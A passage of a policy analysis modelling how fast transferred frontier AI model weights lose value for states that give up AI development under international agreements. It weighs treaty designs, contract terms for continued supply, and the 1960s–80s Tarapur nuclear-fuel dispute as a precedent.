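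| World | Lead over free models at handover | Yearly gain, frontier / free | Lead lasts | Behind the newest model after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | 20 points | 28 / 14 | 17 months | 28 points |
| Transform or Die | 4 points | 28 / 28 | Under 2 months | 28 points |
| Tiered Access | 20 points | 6 / 6 | 40 months | 6 points |
| Adopt for Advantage | 4 points | 6 / 6 | 8 months | 6 points |

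Old weights are worth most in the Tiered Access scenario. After one year, a state's copy is still close to what rivals are using. Its lead over free models shrinks to about 8 points after two years but lasts for more than three. A state that expects this scenario should take a one-time transfer if it can get one.

In Chokepoint World, the copy keeps its absolute value for well over a year because no free model can replace it. Its relative value falls quickly, since a rival with frontier access is 28 points ahead after twelve months. The supplier would be least willing to transfer the weights in this world, because they would also be worth the most to the supplier. Winter-Levy expects American restrictions to become more aggressive if progress speeds up, and advises importing countries to find a position in the AI supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

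*Transform or Die* argues that transferred weights are out of date almost as soon as engineers install them. *Adopt for Advantage* is less pessimistic, since it finds that an eight-month-old model is still nearly as good as the best. But free models are nearly as good too, so a state gains little from a transfer. It would do better to get schools and ministries to use the models they can already download.

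Late 2026 looks most like the Transform or Die scenario. Progress is fast, and Fable 5.2's lead of about 8 points over the best free model in November was small compared with a year's gain at that pace. Cybersecurity is closer to Chokepoint World, because free models are further behind there and the US government has already restricted access.

Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance warns that a country might be able to use its control over a mineral or an energy source as leverage only once before its customers find other suppliers. If a state uses that one chance to obtain a set of model weights, the weights may lose their value even faster than the leverage would have.

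### Weights as insurance

Much of the case for holding weights is that they serve as insurance. The state keeps using the supplier's newest models and needs its own copy only if it loses access to them. The copy's value as insurance depends on how likely a cut-off is and how much loss the copy would prevent if one happened.

Suppose that a state has no access to its supplier's models, and that running the transferred model instead of the best free one saves it 15 units a month on the day of handover. A unit could be a million dollars. The saving shrinks steadily to zero over seven months, as free models catch up. If a cut-off begins *s* months after handover and lasts for the rest of that period, the copy saves

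15 × (7 − s)² / 14

units in total. A cut-off on the first day would save about 52 units, one after two months 27, and one after four months fewer than 10. After seven months the copy saves nothing.

If the risk of a cut-off is 5% a year, spread evenly across the months, the chance that one begins in the seven months when the copy is useful is about 2.9%. The copy would then save 17.5 units on average, a third of the maximum, because most starting dates leave only the less valuable months. Its expected value is 2.9% of 17.5, or about 0.5 units.

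At a million dollars a unit, the copy is therefore worth about half a million dollars as insurance. That is roughly the yearly rent of two B300 servers, the basic fallback priced earlier. A prudent state would rent or buy those servers anyway to run a free model, so the copy adds little to its costs. But half a million dollars is very little to receive for promising to stop building advanced AI.

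A 5% risk may well be too low for China, or for a country on bad terms with Washington, and a 20% risk would raise the value to about 2 units. Leicht calls an outright cut-off a nuclear option because it would wreck the exporter's credibility and its companies' business for a long time, which is a reason to keep the figure low for allies.

Assuming that every month is equally risky probably overstates the copy's value. A supplier that has just handed over its best model is presumably on good terms with the recipient, and a serious quarrel is more likely years later, when the copy is no longer ahead of free models. The copy is also worth less as insurance against a short restriction. If a restriction as long as June's began on the day of handover, a state without its copy would lose about 9 units, or nothing if the restriction applied only to newer models.

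The calculation leaves out deterrence. If having a copy makes a cut-off less harmful, the supplier gains less by threatening one, and the yearly risk of a cut-off may fall. This benefit shrinks as the copy loses its lead over freely downloadable models, so a year-old copy would deter hardly more than a free download would.

The insurance value of a transferred model is small because free models are available, and it would be much larger without them. Suppose the best free model saves 85 units a month compared with having no AI, and the transferred model saves 100. With no free model to fall back on, the transferred model would be worth the full 100 units a month, and no other model would catch up with it. Over a year-long cut-off it would save 1,200 units, so a 5% yearly risk of a cut-off gives an expected value of 60 units a year.

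| What the state can use instead | Saving from a one-year cut-off at handover | Expected value in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Free models that keep improving | 52 units | 0.5 units |
| Only non-Chinese free models | 103 units | 2 units |
| Free models that have stopped improving | 180 units | 9 units |
| No free models | 1,200 units | 60 units |

The copy is worth about 120 times as much in the last row as in the first, although the weights and the risk are the same in every row.

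The second row applies to governments that won't trust Chinese software. For them, the transferred model would stay ahead for about 14 months instead of seven. The insurance would be worth four times as much, because a cut-off would be more likely to happen while the model was still useful and would cause a larger loss on average if it did. Reiners reports that Europe is becoming warier of Chinese technology, but he also thinks Chinese open-weight models may prove irresistible there because they perform comparably to American ones and are much cheaper to run.

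## How limits on AI development would change the ageing of weights

A copy of a model is worth far more as insurance when other models improve slowly, and an agreement to limit AI development would slow at least some of them. The yearly gain in capability, r, has been about 14 points on Epoch's index since late 2024, and about 28 in the second half of 2026. How much an agreement would lower r depends on who has to stop development.

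### If everyone stops

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, expects superintelligence (AI better than people at all mental work) to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI to prevent this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts AI progress, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI.

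The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP (single arithmetic operations). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, used about three times that many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and can use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission.

Further training of an existing model, including transferred weights, would be limited to 10^23 FLOP. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters could be trained on about 160 billion tokens of new text in one run, or more than a million books. The holder would need the inspectors' approval to go beyond 16 billion tokens, and would still have to stop the model from losing older abilities. But the limit leaves plenty of room to keep a model's knowledge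 up to date.

A limit on computing power alone would not stop progress. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year as methods improved. If that rate continued and the transferred model took 10^27 FLOP to train, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would match it after a little over six years, since 3^6.3 is about 1,000. A breakthrough could shorten that. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also expects better data and algorithms to keep improving models under a limit on training compute.

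Scher and colleagues therefore also restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose models, more efficient AI chips, and approaches to AI other than machine learning. Applied work such as medical diagnosis could continue. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, few enough to track through interviews and whistleblowers.

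Enforcing the research limits may be less critical than this suggests. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model new methods as coming from experiments that need computing power. In their model, the growth of AI time horizons is proportional to the growth of compute, so freezing compute would eventually halt most progress in methods too. But they assume that compute holds research back more than labour does, and that AI doing the research would not bring rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats the automation of AI research as likely, which would make the limits more important and harder to check.

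If the research limits hold, r is zero. If they fail but nobody trains with more compute than before, r falls from 14 points to about 6. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. Methods that improve threefold a year then account for about 40% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, and 40% of 14 is about 6.

If r is zero, a transferred model that is 8 points ahead of free models at signing stays 8 points ahead. It also stays level with the models the state's rivals use, provided the supplier transferred its best model. Anthropic gave its Mythos models only to selected partners, so the best model on sale may not be the best that exists, and a freeze would make that gap permanent.

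The copy would also stay cheap to run, because the research limits would stop most of the improvements in models and chips that make old weights expensive by comparison.

### Whether the holder could run its copy

A state accepts transferred weights so that nobody else can turn its model off. The MIRI draft would take away much of that independence by requiring each signatory to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites that inspectors can monitor, within 120 days. MIRI's *Summary* compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

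Hardware below this limit cannot hold a model as large as Kimi K3, whose weights take up 1.56 terabytes, because 16 H100s have only 1.28 terabytes of fast memory. One server of eight B300s can hold the model, but it has the computing power of at least 18 H100s. Even the basic fallback of one or two servers, which nearly every government could afford, would therefore have to be at a monitored site.

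The owner keeps its chips and can use them remotely to run existing models. But inspectors can have the chips switched off if they can't verify what the chips are doing, and the draft allows for built-in mechanisms that would let the coalition's Executive Council disable them remotely. The council would initially consist of the United States and China. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of 15 states, ten of them elected. Under the later version, a recipient state would depend on two governments to keep its chips running, one of which is probably its supplier.

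Inspectors might also want to know what the holder uses the model for. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models could not speed up AI research much, so they concentrated on training. They add that a model able to automate a substantial part of AI development would require controls on inference, which would be more invasive. Frontier models of late 2026 are much closer to that point, since AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic. Under such controls, ministries would have to let foreign inspectors check some of their work, though the draft allows lighter inspection at sensitive sites.

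The draft agreement transfers no weights. Signatories get access to a model they didn't train only if its owner grants it. A transfer would have to be promised separately, perhaps to persuade smaller states to sign, and the recipient should ask for a guarantee that its chips can keep running the model.

### Progress outside the agreement

A freeze on AI development would hold the frontier in place only until a developer outside the freeze caught up. If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up in about six months. If China stopped too and nobody restrained other countries, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. To prevent that, Scher and colleagues propose export controls on chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes.

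During a pause, an outsider may take longer to catch up than its distance from the frontier suggests. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause, a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. As it gets closer to a leader that has stopped, it has less left to learn and its progress slows. Distillation has the same limit, because a developer can copy a frontier model's answers but has no better model to learn from once the frontier stops.

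A transferred model would therefore hold its rank for about two years or more even if the coalition failed to restrain outsiders. After that, the holder could download a better model if the outsider published its weights, but would otherwise fall behind a state that had made no commitments.

### If one joint project continues

Some proposals would stop most AI development but let one international project continue. William MacAskill sets out such a plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. MacAskill calls the note a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

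The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay one or more companies to train models, in runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP outside it. The United States would hold 52% of the votes.

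The plan also guards against the United States taking full control of the data centres once the project has built AGI. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give a part to each founding member, and two-thirds of the members (six of the nine) would have to agree to unlock the model. A model has to be unlocked to run, so encryption mainly protects the stored file. To protect the running model, the project would put half of the data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in every data centre.

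A part of the weights gives its holder only a say in whether to unlock the model. Germany couldn't run the model with its part, but Germany and any three other founding members could keep it locked. The split protects the smaller founders against the largest, but it offers nothing to states that join later or stay outside, since they hold no part.

States outside the project can be "in good standing" if they don't train models above 10^27 FLOP without permission and don't attack members. In return they get cheap but restricted API access, trade in AI products, a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the profits. MacAskill reserves a total of 10% of the equity for these states, half divided equally and half by population.

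If 150 states qualified, a state with 1% of their combined population would own about 0.08% of the project. If the project made a yearly profit of $100 billion, the state would receive about $83 million. That is close to the $92 million a year it costs to rent 3,500 B300 chips, which could run a chat model for 10 million people. But MacAskill lists the right to buy frontier chips as a benefit for members only, so the state might have the money for its own service and still be unable to get the hardware.

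Such a state also gives up its closeness to the frontier, which made its cooperation valuable. Finke puts China about seven months behind the United States, which is about 8 points if models gain 14 points a year. If China stopped at that distance and the project kept gaining at that rate, China's own best model would be 36 points behind after two years. By then, a threat to resume training would worry the members much less, while losing access to the project's models would hurt China more every month.

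MacAskill's voting rules offer some protection, because deciding that a state is no longer in good standing takes two-thirds of the votes and at least six of the nine founders. The United States couldn't act alone, as it did when it issued its order to Anthropic in June 2026. But an outside state couldn't block the decision, because even if the 10% reserved for states in good standing carried votes, it would fall well short of the third needed.

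A copy of an existing model would be a useful addition to these terms, since the holder would keep it even after losing a vote. Free models might also improve more slowly if most of the world observed the limit of 10^27 FLOP. If they gained 7 points a year, half the project's pace, the copy would stay ahead of them for about 14 months. But after one year it would be 14 points behind the project's newest model.

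### If only the recipients stop

In the bargain that Dennis and colleagues describe, only the recipients cut their own AI development. If they get a one-time transfer in return and the leader keeps developing AI at full speed, the agreement does not slow development of the models that make the transferred weights obsolete. The weights stay ahead of free models for about seven months, as they would without any limits, or for less than four months at the pace of late 2026.

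A state with a strong AI industry, such as China, could lose more than it gains from the deal. If China refuses, it stays about 8 points behind the American frontier. If it accepts, it draws level on the first day and then falls behind by 14 points a year. After seven months it is no better off than if it had kept training its own models, and after two years it is 28 points behind instead of 8. Summed over the two years, the early gain is about 27 point-months and the later loss about 171.

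Comparing the copy with free models would hide this loss. Without new Chinese models to download, the copy would stay ahead of free ones for about 14 months instead of seven. The transfer would look twice as valuable because the recipient had given up its own best alternative.

For a state with no frontier programme, the deal is harmless but worth very little. The state has a better model for about half a year and then goes back to free ones.

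Supplier states might slow down for their own reasons. Anthropic's chief executive called for this in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that work on preventing risks needs time to keep up with capabilities (Amodei, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes AI forecasts, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as controlling when developers reach a given level of capability.

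The result by Whitfill and colleagues suggests roughly what would happen if the growth of compute halved. The time horizon of new models would double every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, so it would grow about threefold in a year instead of tenfold. If points on Epoch's index follow the same rule, r would fall from 14 to 7, and the copy would lead free models for about 14 months. A recipient could ask for a limit on the supplier's pace, but a clause promising successor models would protect the recipient more directly.

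The table applies r to each arrangement, for a copy that starts level with the best model and 8 points ahead of free ones. The insurance value uses the same invented units and 5% yearly risk of a cut-off as before. In the first row, it includes only savings made within the first year, so it is half the 9 units given earlier for a year-long cut-off.

| Who stops | Yearly gain of the newest models / free models | Copy leads free models for | Points behind the newest model after a year | Insurance value |
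|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, and research limits hold | 0 / 0 | As long as the limits hold | 0 | 4.5 units in the first year |
| Everyone, but methods keep improving | 6 / 6 | 16 months | 6 | 3 units |
| Everyone except a joint project | 14 / 7 | 14 months | 14 | 2 units |
| Only recipients, while suppliers slow down | 7 / 7 | 14 months | 7 | 2 units |
| Only recipients, while suppliers race | 14 / 14 | 7 months | 14 | 0.5 units |
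| Only recipients, at the pace of late 2026 | 28 / 28 | 3 to 4 months | 28 | 0.1 units |

In the first year alone, the copy is worth about 40 times as much when everyone stops development as when suppliers continue at their late-2026 pace. The copy has that higher value only if the holder is allowed to run the model, and it would be worth nothing if the council disabled the holder's chips.

### If the agreement collapses

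A general halt may not last long. In Gan's model of a pause, compute keeps growing while everyone waits, so the longer the pause lasts, the sooner a country that secretly resumes training can pass the frozen frontier and the less time the others have to respond. In his numerical example, cooperation holds for just under 19 months. Finke proposes a five-year term with a possible two-year extension, and would let a state leave after four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He warns that developers who don't expect a renewal could spend the last months preparing to restart at full speed.

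The holder of transferred weights would start that new race with a model as good as anyone's but would fall behind quickly. In Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compute doubles every six months and the speed of research rises with its square root. After a one-year pause, developers would have four times the compute and do research twice as fast. If r doubled from 14 to 28 as a result, the newest models would be 14 points ahead of the copy within six months. After a two-year pause, they would gain the same lead in three months.

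These figures are illustrative. The MIRI draft would make a restart slower, because the Executive Council could limit chip production to little more than what is needed to replace old chips. Developers would then resume at roughly their old pace. But the holder would still have to rebuild its research teams, while the former leaders might have kept theirs for safety work or permitted applications.

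A state that withdrew from the MIRI agreement on its own would do much worse. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters or make them unusable. It could keep the weights, but its remaining hardware would be too small to run a model the size of Kimi K3. Other signatories could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

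If MacAskill's project broke up, a state in good standing would lose its API access and its share of the profits. The weights might stay locked if fewer than six founders could agree, but the United States would have half the data centres and could begin training again. An outside state with its own copy of an older model could still run it, and would also be free to train new models on whatever chips it had obtained.

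If only the recipients had stopped development, a collapse of the agreement would release them from their promise but leave the suppliers' lead intact. After two years, China's copy of the weights would be 28 points behind the newest model. The best free model made elsewhere would be about 16 points behind, so China's developers would do better to start from that. Their own models had been 8 points behind before China signed.

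## Contract terms that would keep supply going

The simplest remedy for a one-time transfer is a promise of further transfers. The supplier could also guarantee that the recipient's model never exceeds a set age, sell the recipient chips, or keep the weights and accept a penalty if it ends access. States that trust none of these promises could build models together.

### New weights on a schedule

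Suppose the supplier hands over its best model every k months, and the frontier gains r points a month. The recipient is level with the frontier on delivery day and then falls behind until the next delivery. Its shortfall is

r × k at worst, and r × k / 2 on average

If the frontier advances 14 points a year, a recipient whose weights are renewed yearly is 7 points behind on average and 14 at worst. Renewal every six months halves both figures. After a one-time transfer, the recipient is 28 points behind in two years, and the gap keeps growing.

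Late deliveries add to the shortfall. If every model arrives d months after its release, the average shortfall becomes r × (d + k/2) and the worst case r × (d + k). Some delay is likely, because the supplier needs an export licence and its engineers have to get the model working on unfamiliar machines. Leicht notes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that by late May 2026 a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model, and he expects similar delays with later ones.

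| New weights every | Points behind if on time: average / worst | Points behind if three months late: average / worst |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.75 / 3.5 | 5.25 / 7 |
| 6 months | 3.5 / 7 | 7 / 10.5 |
| 12 months | 7 / 14 | 10.5 / 17.5 |

Deliveries every six months that always arrive three months late are no better on average than yearly deliveries that arrive on time. At the pace of late 2026, every figure in the table doubles.

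The formula treats progress as smooth, but models come out in jumps and the supplier knows its release plans. If Anthropic had owed a state its best model on 1 November 2026, it could have delivered Fable 5.1. Eight days later it released Fable 5.2, which scores 8 points higher, and the state would have waited until May for it. Tying each delivery to a release would be safer, for instance by making it due within 30 days of a model going on sale. The recipient would then be only about one point behind.

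With renewal, the supplier gives up its exclusive hold on every model instead of just one. In return it keeps some influence over the recipient, because it can withhold the next delivery if the recipient goes back to building advanced AI. The recipient worries that the supplier can also withhold it for any other reason.

### A limit on the model's age

The parties could agree that the recipient's model will never be more than a set number of months behind the frontier, instead of fixing delivery dates. The supplier could then choose when to deliver within that limit, and it would not be penalized for a slow year in AI.

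A supplier that wants to protect its lead will use most of the time the clause allows. A six-month limit could therefore leave the recipient only about one point above the best free model, while a three-month limit could leave it more than four points above. A limit longer than about seven months would let the supplier deliver a model no better than one the recipient could download for free.

The parties would probably argue about which models the contract covers. The supplier would want it to cover only models on general sale, which would exclude Anthropic's Mythos models and any unreleased models. An inspector would need access to the developer's unreleased models to check a broader clause. Even METR could not publish most of its best evidence about Anthropic.

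The parties would also argue about how to measure the lag. Open models trail closed ones by nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, so the same model could meet or break a six-month limit depending on the test. The margin of error in Epoch's scores equals about two months of progress. Release dates are easier to check, but if the contract used them, a supplier could meet the limit with a small update to an old model.

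Leicht demands that partner countries get any model on sale in the United States, which he calls access parity in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. This term requires no measurement, and anyone can check whether the supplier is keeping to it. But it would not have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from everybody. As Leicht points out, foreign customers still had parity with American ones.

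He thinks parity is still worth having because it guards against a future in which American firms have plenty of frontier AI and foreign firms don't. If Washington lets every American company use a model, it can hardly argue that the model is too dangerous for an ally. Parity with the US government, or with the partners that got Mythos, would be much harder to negotiate. He expects foreign firms and agencies would first have to meet American standards on cybersecurity and ties to China.

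### Chips in the recipient's own country

A promise of chips could cover a set number of chips a year, spare parts and a commitment to grant export licences. It costs the supplier state little money, since the recipient pays for the chips, but while chips are scarce, each one sold abroad leaves one fewer for American companies.

Chips that a state owns protect it better than a rented service does, but they wear out, and the seller's government can attach conditions to them. The Brookings Institution's *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives the example of Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and factories. Its planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips will be in Japan but will still be exposed to American controls. Brookings suggests that countries jointly buy and store chips, and keep open-weight models as a fallback.

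### Data-centre sites in exchange for access

Leicht proposes a deal in which the supplier has something to lose. A country offers an American AI or cloud company a site, quick permits and cheap or guaranteed electricity, and the company pays for the data centre and the chips. In return, the company guarantees in the contract that it will always provide its frontier models. If it breaks the guarantee, the country can cut off the electricity, leaving the company with an expensive data centre it can't use. This potential loss gives companies a reason to lobby against the US government if it wants to restrict access.

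Speed is the country's main selling point. A large data centre normally takes 18 to 24 months to build, and Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a country able to offer a gigawatt in one to two years could probably get parity in return. In *The Moonshot*, an essay on what it would cost other countries to build frontier AI, he estimates that a gigawatt requires roughly 550,000 chips and $50 billion.

The deal would also be a good source of computing power. If the contract reserved an eighth of a one-gigawatt site for the host government, the government would have about 70,000 chips, enough for a million officials to use agents.

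*Demonstrating Restraint* uses the term "tying hands" for such commitments, which penalize the promiser only if it breaks the promise. As with deposits in escrow, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial later. Fifty billion dollars is already about 7% of the more than $700 billion that Brookings expects five American companies to invest in 2026. The stake also loses value as the chips age, unless the company keeps adding new ones.

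A bigger weakness is that the company bears the loss but the government makes the decision. The US government issued the June order even though it cost Anthropic sales of its best models. Leicht argues that lobbying for a narrow exception would work better, because someone involved in the decision would need only a small reason not to harm an ally.

Existing deals haven't tested the idea. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the United Arab Emirates had enough trouble getting permission to import chips and was in no position to ask for guaranteed models. OpenAI partly withdrew from a planned data centre in Norway, which Microsoft took over. A technology agreement between the UK and the United States stalled after American negotiators brought up food safety standards, and OpenAI backed out of its British data centre, citing copyright rules and energy prices. A company loses little money if it leaves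 before it has built anything, so the host has little protection in the first year or two.

Leicht prefers contracts with companies because the US government tends to link technology deals to unrelated disputes. The EU asked it for a guarantee and didn't get one.

### Three risks and the terms that answer them

Leicht distinguishes three things an importer of AI should fear. The exporter may raise prices, as a software company does with customers who can't easily leave. It may restrict supply, as OPEC does with oil. Or it may cut the importer off completely, as Russia did with gas.

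A country should be able to switch models so that competition keeps prices down. Its data centre contracts shouldn't tie it to one developer, and its own software should work with models from several.

Supply is harder to protect while chips are scarce. US politicians have already considered giving American buyers first refusal on American chips, and Leicht thinks they may do the same for AI services. An exporter can also invent a shortage that no contract covers. Leicht recommends buying from several companies in several countries and having some computing power at home.

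He doesn't think a country can fully protect itself against a cut-off. He argues that running a whole economy on home-built models would be so inefficient that the country would be "broke by the time wartime comes around". He suggests a secure national data centre for defence and other essential work, and a weaker developer in a friendly country as a fallback. For Europe, that could be the French company Mistral.

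| Term | Higher prices | Squeezed supply | Complete cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights on a schedule | Helps, if the state can run them itself | Helps only with enough chips | Softens it for some months |
| Age limit or access parity | No | No | No |
| Chips the state owns | Helps | Yes | Yes, until the chips wear out |
| Data-centre site for access | Only if the contract fixes prices | Yes, with a reserved share | Makes it costly for the company |
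| Several suppliers, and software that works with all of them | Yes | Partly | Not if one government controls them all |
| A developer in an allied country | Partly | Partly | Yes, with a weaker model |

Age limits and parity terms set the quality of the model, so they have no effect in any of these columns. A contract would need to combine them with terms on price and quantity.

### Building models together

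A group of countries could avoid depending on foreign suppliers by training its own frontier models. This doesn't fit easily with an agreement in which states give up building advanced AI. It suits states that refuse such an agreement or want a plan in case the supplier breaks it.

Cost estimates differ widely. Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion and the largest computing cluster $20.6 billion. They start from a $480 million run in 2025 and assume growth continues at its past rate of 2.4 times a year. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, puts the whole project at about $500 billion over four years, including $275 billion to $300 billion for 3 million chips and the data centres to house them. He describes his figures as an informed guess.

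The estimates differ mostly because they count different things. Abecassis and colleagues price one run and one cluster, and say that a leading company may pay for several of each in a year. Leicht prices a company that can stay at the frontier, which also needs chips for experiments, the later stages of training and the coding agents that do much of its research. His estimate is the better guide for a state that wants continuing supply, because a single model would become obsolete as quickly as a transferred one. He told 80,000 Hours that a delay of six months would add at least another $100 billion.

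Existing companies are far below this scale. Mistral raised $2 billion, or 0.4% of Leicht's budget, in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML (Fortune, 2026). The EU opened a tender in July for up to seven large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and a target of €20 billion in private investment, according to Brookings.

Supporters reply that countries can pool the chips they have. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point to distributed training, in which data centres in different countries train the same model. But they also say that nobody has yet shown that the newest methods work at the scale of the largest models, and that Europe has about a tenth as much working AI computing power as the United States.

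The United States could also stop the project, which would need American chips and probably, in its early stages, American coding agents. Washington could offer individual members a better deal to leave, and Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and have each make a nonrefundable advance payment of most of its share. Splitting the encrypted weights among the members would prevent any one of them from taking the model, but wouldn't help if the chip supply stopped.

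Leicht himself expects the project won't happen, and would try exchanging data-centre sites for access first. Brookings thinks a group of middle powers can't match American spending and should concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals and power grids. Even this narrower effort would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years.

In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes a cheaper alternative. Countries would first pool their control over things the American AI industry needs, such as Dutch chip-making machines, Korean memory and Canadian energy, and use it to bargain for access. ASML alone has brought Europe almost no influence, because the United States can retaliate in trade, finance and defence, but a group might do better. If the group fell apart, its members would have learnt, before spending the money, that they couldn't hold together for the $500 billion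 project either.

### What the recipient has when supply stops

Regular deliveries leave the recipient with a fairly new model if the supplier breaks the contract, though they don't prevent a breach. Each delivered model stays ahead of free models for about seven months. If a breach is equally likely on any day, the recipient has on average about four months of that lead left with half-yearly deliveries, five and a half with quarterly deliveries, and two with yearly deliveries. The yearly figure is low because the recipient's copy is no better than a free model for five months of each year.

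The insurance calculation valued a single transfer at about 0.5 units in total. By the same calculation, yearly renewal is worth 0.5 units a year and half-yearly renewal about 1 unit a year. At a million dollars a unit, both amounts are still small. Most of the value of renewal comes from using newer models while the supplier is delivering them.

Putting each new model in escrow would protect the recipient almost as well, unless a long dispute delayed its release. A three-month dispute would cut the lead of a recipient on a half-yearly schedule from four months to just over one.

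The supplier also loses something by stopping if the contract then frees the recipient from its own promises. This threat is weaker for weights than it appears, because a state that has closed its AI laboratories can't restart them quickly. The same kind of threat did have an effect in the case of an Indian nuclear power station.

### The reactors at Tarapur

In a 30-year agreement made in 1963, the United States agreed to supply all the enriched uranium for a power station that an American company was to build at Tarapur, north of Bombay. India agreed to use only American fuel there, according to the American Presidency Project's *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*, a 1978 message to Congress from President Jimmy Carter. India's other nuclear power stations used natural uranium, which it could supply itself.

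India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, and from 1975 American fuel deliveries to its Tarapur power station came very late. In March 1978 India was still waiting for 7.6 tonnes due the previous September, about five months' supply for a station that needed 17 to 21 tonnes a year. The prime minister, Morarji Desai, told the lower house of parliament that the station was already producing less electricity (Lok Sabha, 1978).

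Members asked him why India didn't buy its fuel elsewhere. He answered that the Americans had delayed the fuel but not refused it, so India was still bound to use only theirs. If they refused, India would be free to find another supplier and to reprocess the used fuel, which separates out plutonium that can be used in bombs.

Carter had promised the Indian parliament in January 1978 that the fuel would come, but he needed the approval of an independent regulator. Its members split two to two in April, and he overruled them. By then Congress had passed a law that would end fuel exports, after a grace period, to countries that didn't open all their nuclear sites to inspection, which India refused to do.

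The regulator turned down two more shipments in May 1980, and Carter overruled it again. *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter, 1980) approved 39.7 tonnes of fuel, about two years' supply, and spare parts. One of his reasons was that India might otherwise claim that the United States had broken the agreement and feel free to reprocess the fuel it already had. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 97 against him, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1980 Scorecard Vote* (1980). India received one of the two shipments.

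Washington then said that the 1978 law prevented it from sending more fuel. India replied that a new American law couldn't change the 1963 agreement. In July 1982 the Americans proposed that France take over as supplier on the same terms. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the upper house in October that France now wanted inspections to continue after 1993, as the Americans had, and that India wouldn't agree. In the same debate, a member claimed that Tarapur was running at 40 to 50% of its capacity and had fuel until 1984 (Rajya Sabha, *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982).

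France supplied Tarapur's fuel until the agreement ended in 1993. China and later Russia took its place, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The US State Department protested against a Russian shipment in 2001, and Russia stopped supplying fuel in 2004 but had resumed by 2006. The station survived four interruptions or changes of supplier.

A state with transferred weights would find a cutoff harder to manage. India could make its remaining fuel last longer by running its reactors at reduced power, but a model becomes obsolete at the same speed however little its owner uses it. French uranium was also as good as American uranium. If the United States stopped supplying frontier models, only China might offer something close, and free models would at first be worse than the last model delivered.

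The Indian case suggests some wording. A recipient shouldn't promise to use only one supplier's models. The contract should treat a delivery that is, say, 60 days late as a refusal and list the recipient's obligations that end at that point, so that the supplier can't hold the recipient to its promises while sending nothing. Carter's concern about reprocessing shows that such a clause can influence a supplier, though it brought India only one more shipment.

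No contract wording could have solved the other problem, which was that the president wanted to deliver but the regulator and Congress didn't. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes a similar difficulty, that a sincere promise can fail because the people in power change, or change their minds. Congressional approval would make an American promise about AI stronger, but a later Congress could still override it with a new law.

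### Why a supplier might refuse

Misuse is the most serious objection to repeated transfers. Each delivery would update the recipient's hacking abilities as well as its translation and office work, and the supplier couldn't see how the recipient used the model. Leicht proposes sharing the most dangerous models only with organisations that meet a common security standard. That may not satisfy Washington. In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Tom Reed cited a *Wired* report that the June order was partly a reaction to Anthropic giving Mythos to the Korean company SK Telecom, which officials said had links to China.

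The supplier could remove hacking skills before delivery, but the recipient would then have a weaker model for defending its own networks.

Theft becomes more likely with every copy delivered. Suppose each copy has a 2% chance of being stolen while it is still ahead of free models. With ten recipients and two deliveries a year, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. With one delivery a year, it is about 18%. Leicht says that many countries haven't begun to secure their data centres, and advises those that want American models to start doing so. Keeping the weights at a few well-guarded sites run by the developer would reduce the risk, but the recipient would have no copy of its own.

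Suppliers would also lose sales, because a state with its own weights could serve its whole population without paying the developer. Leicht doubts that developers can recover their research costs if competitors copy their models within six months. The supplier could charge a fee for each delivery, limit the weights to government use, or wait a few months before handing them over, though each month of delay would shorten the recipient's lead over free models.

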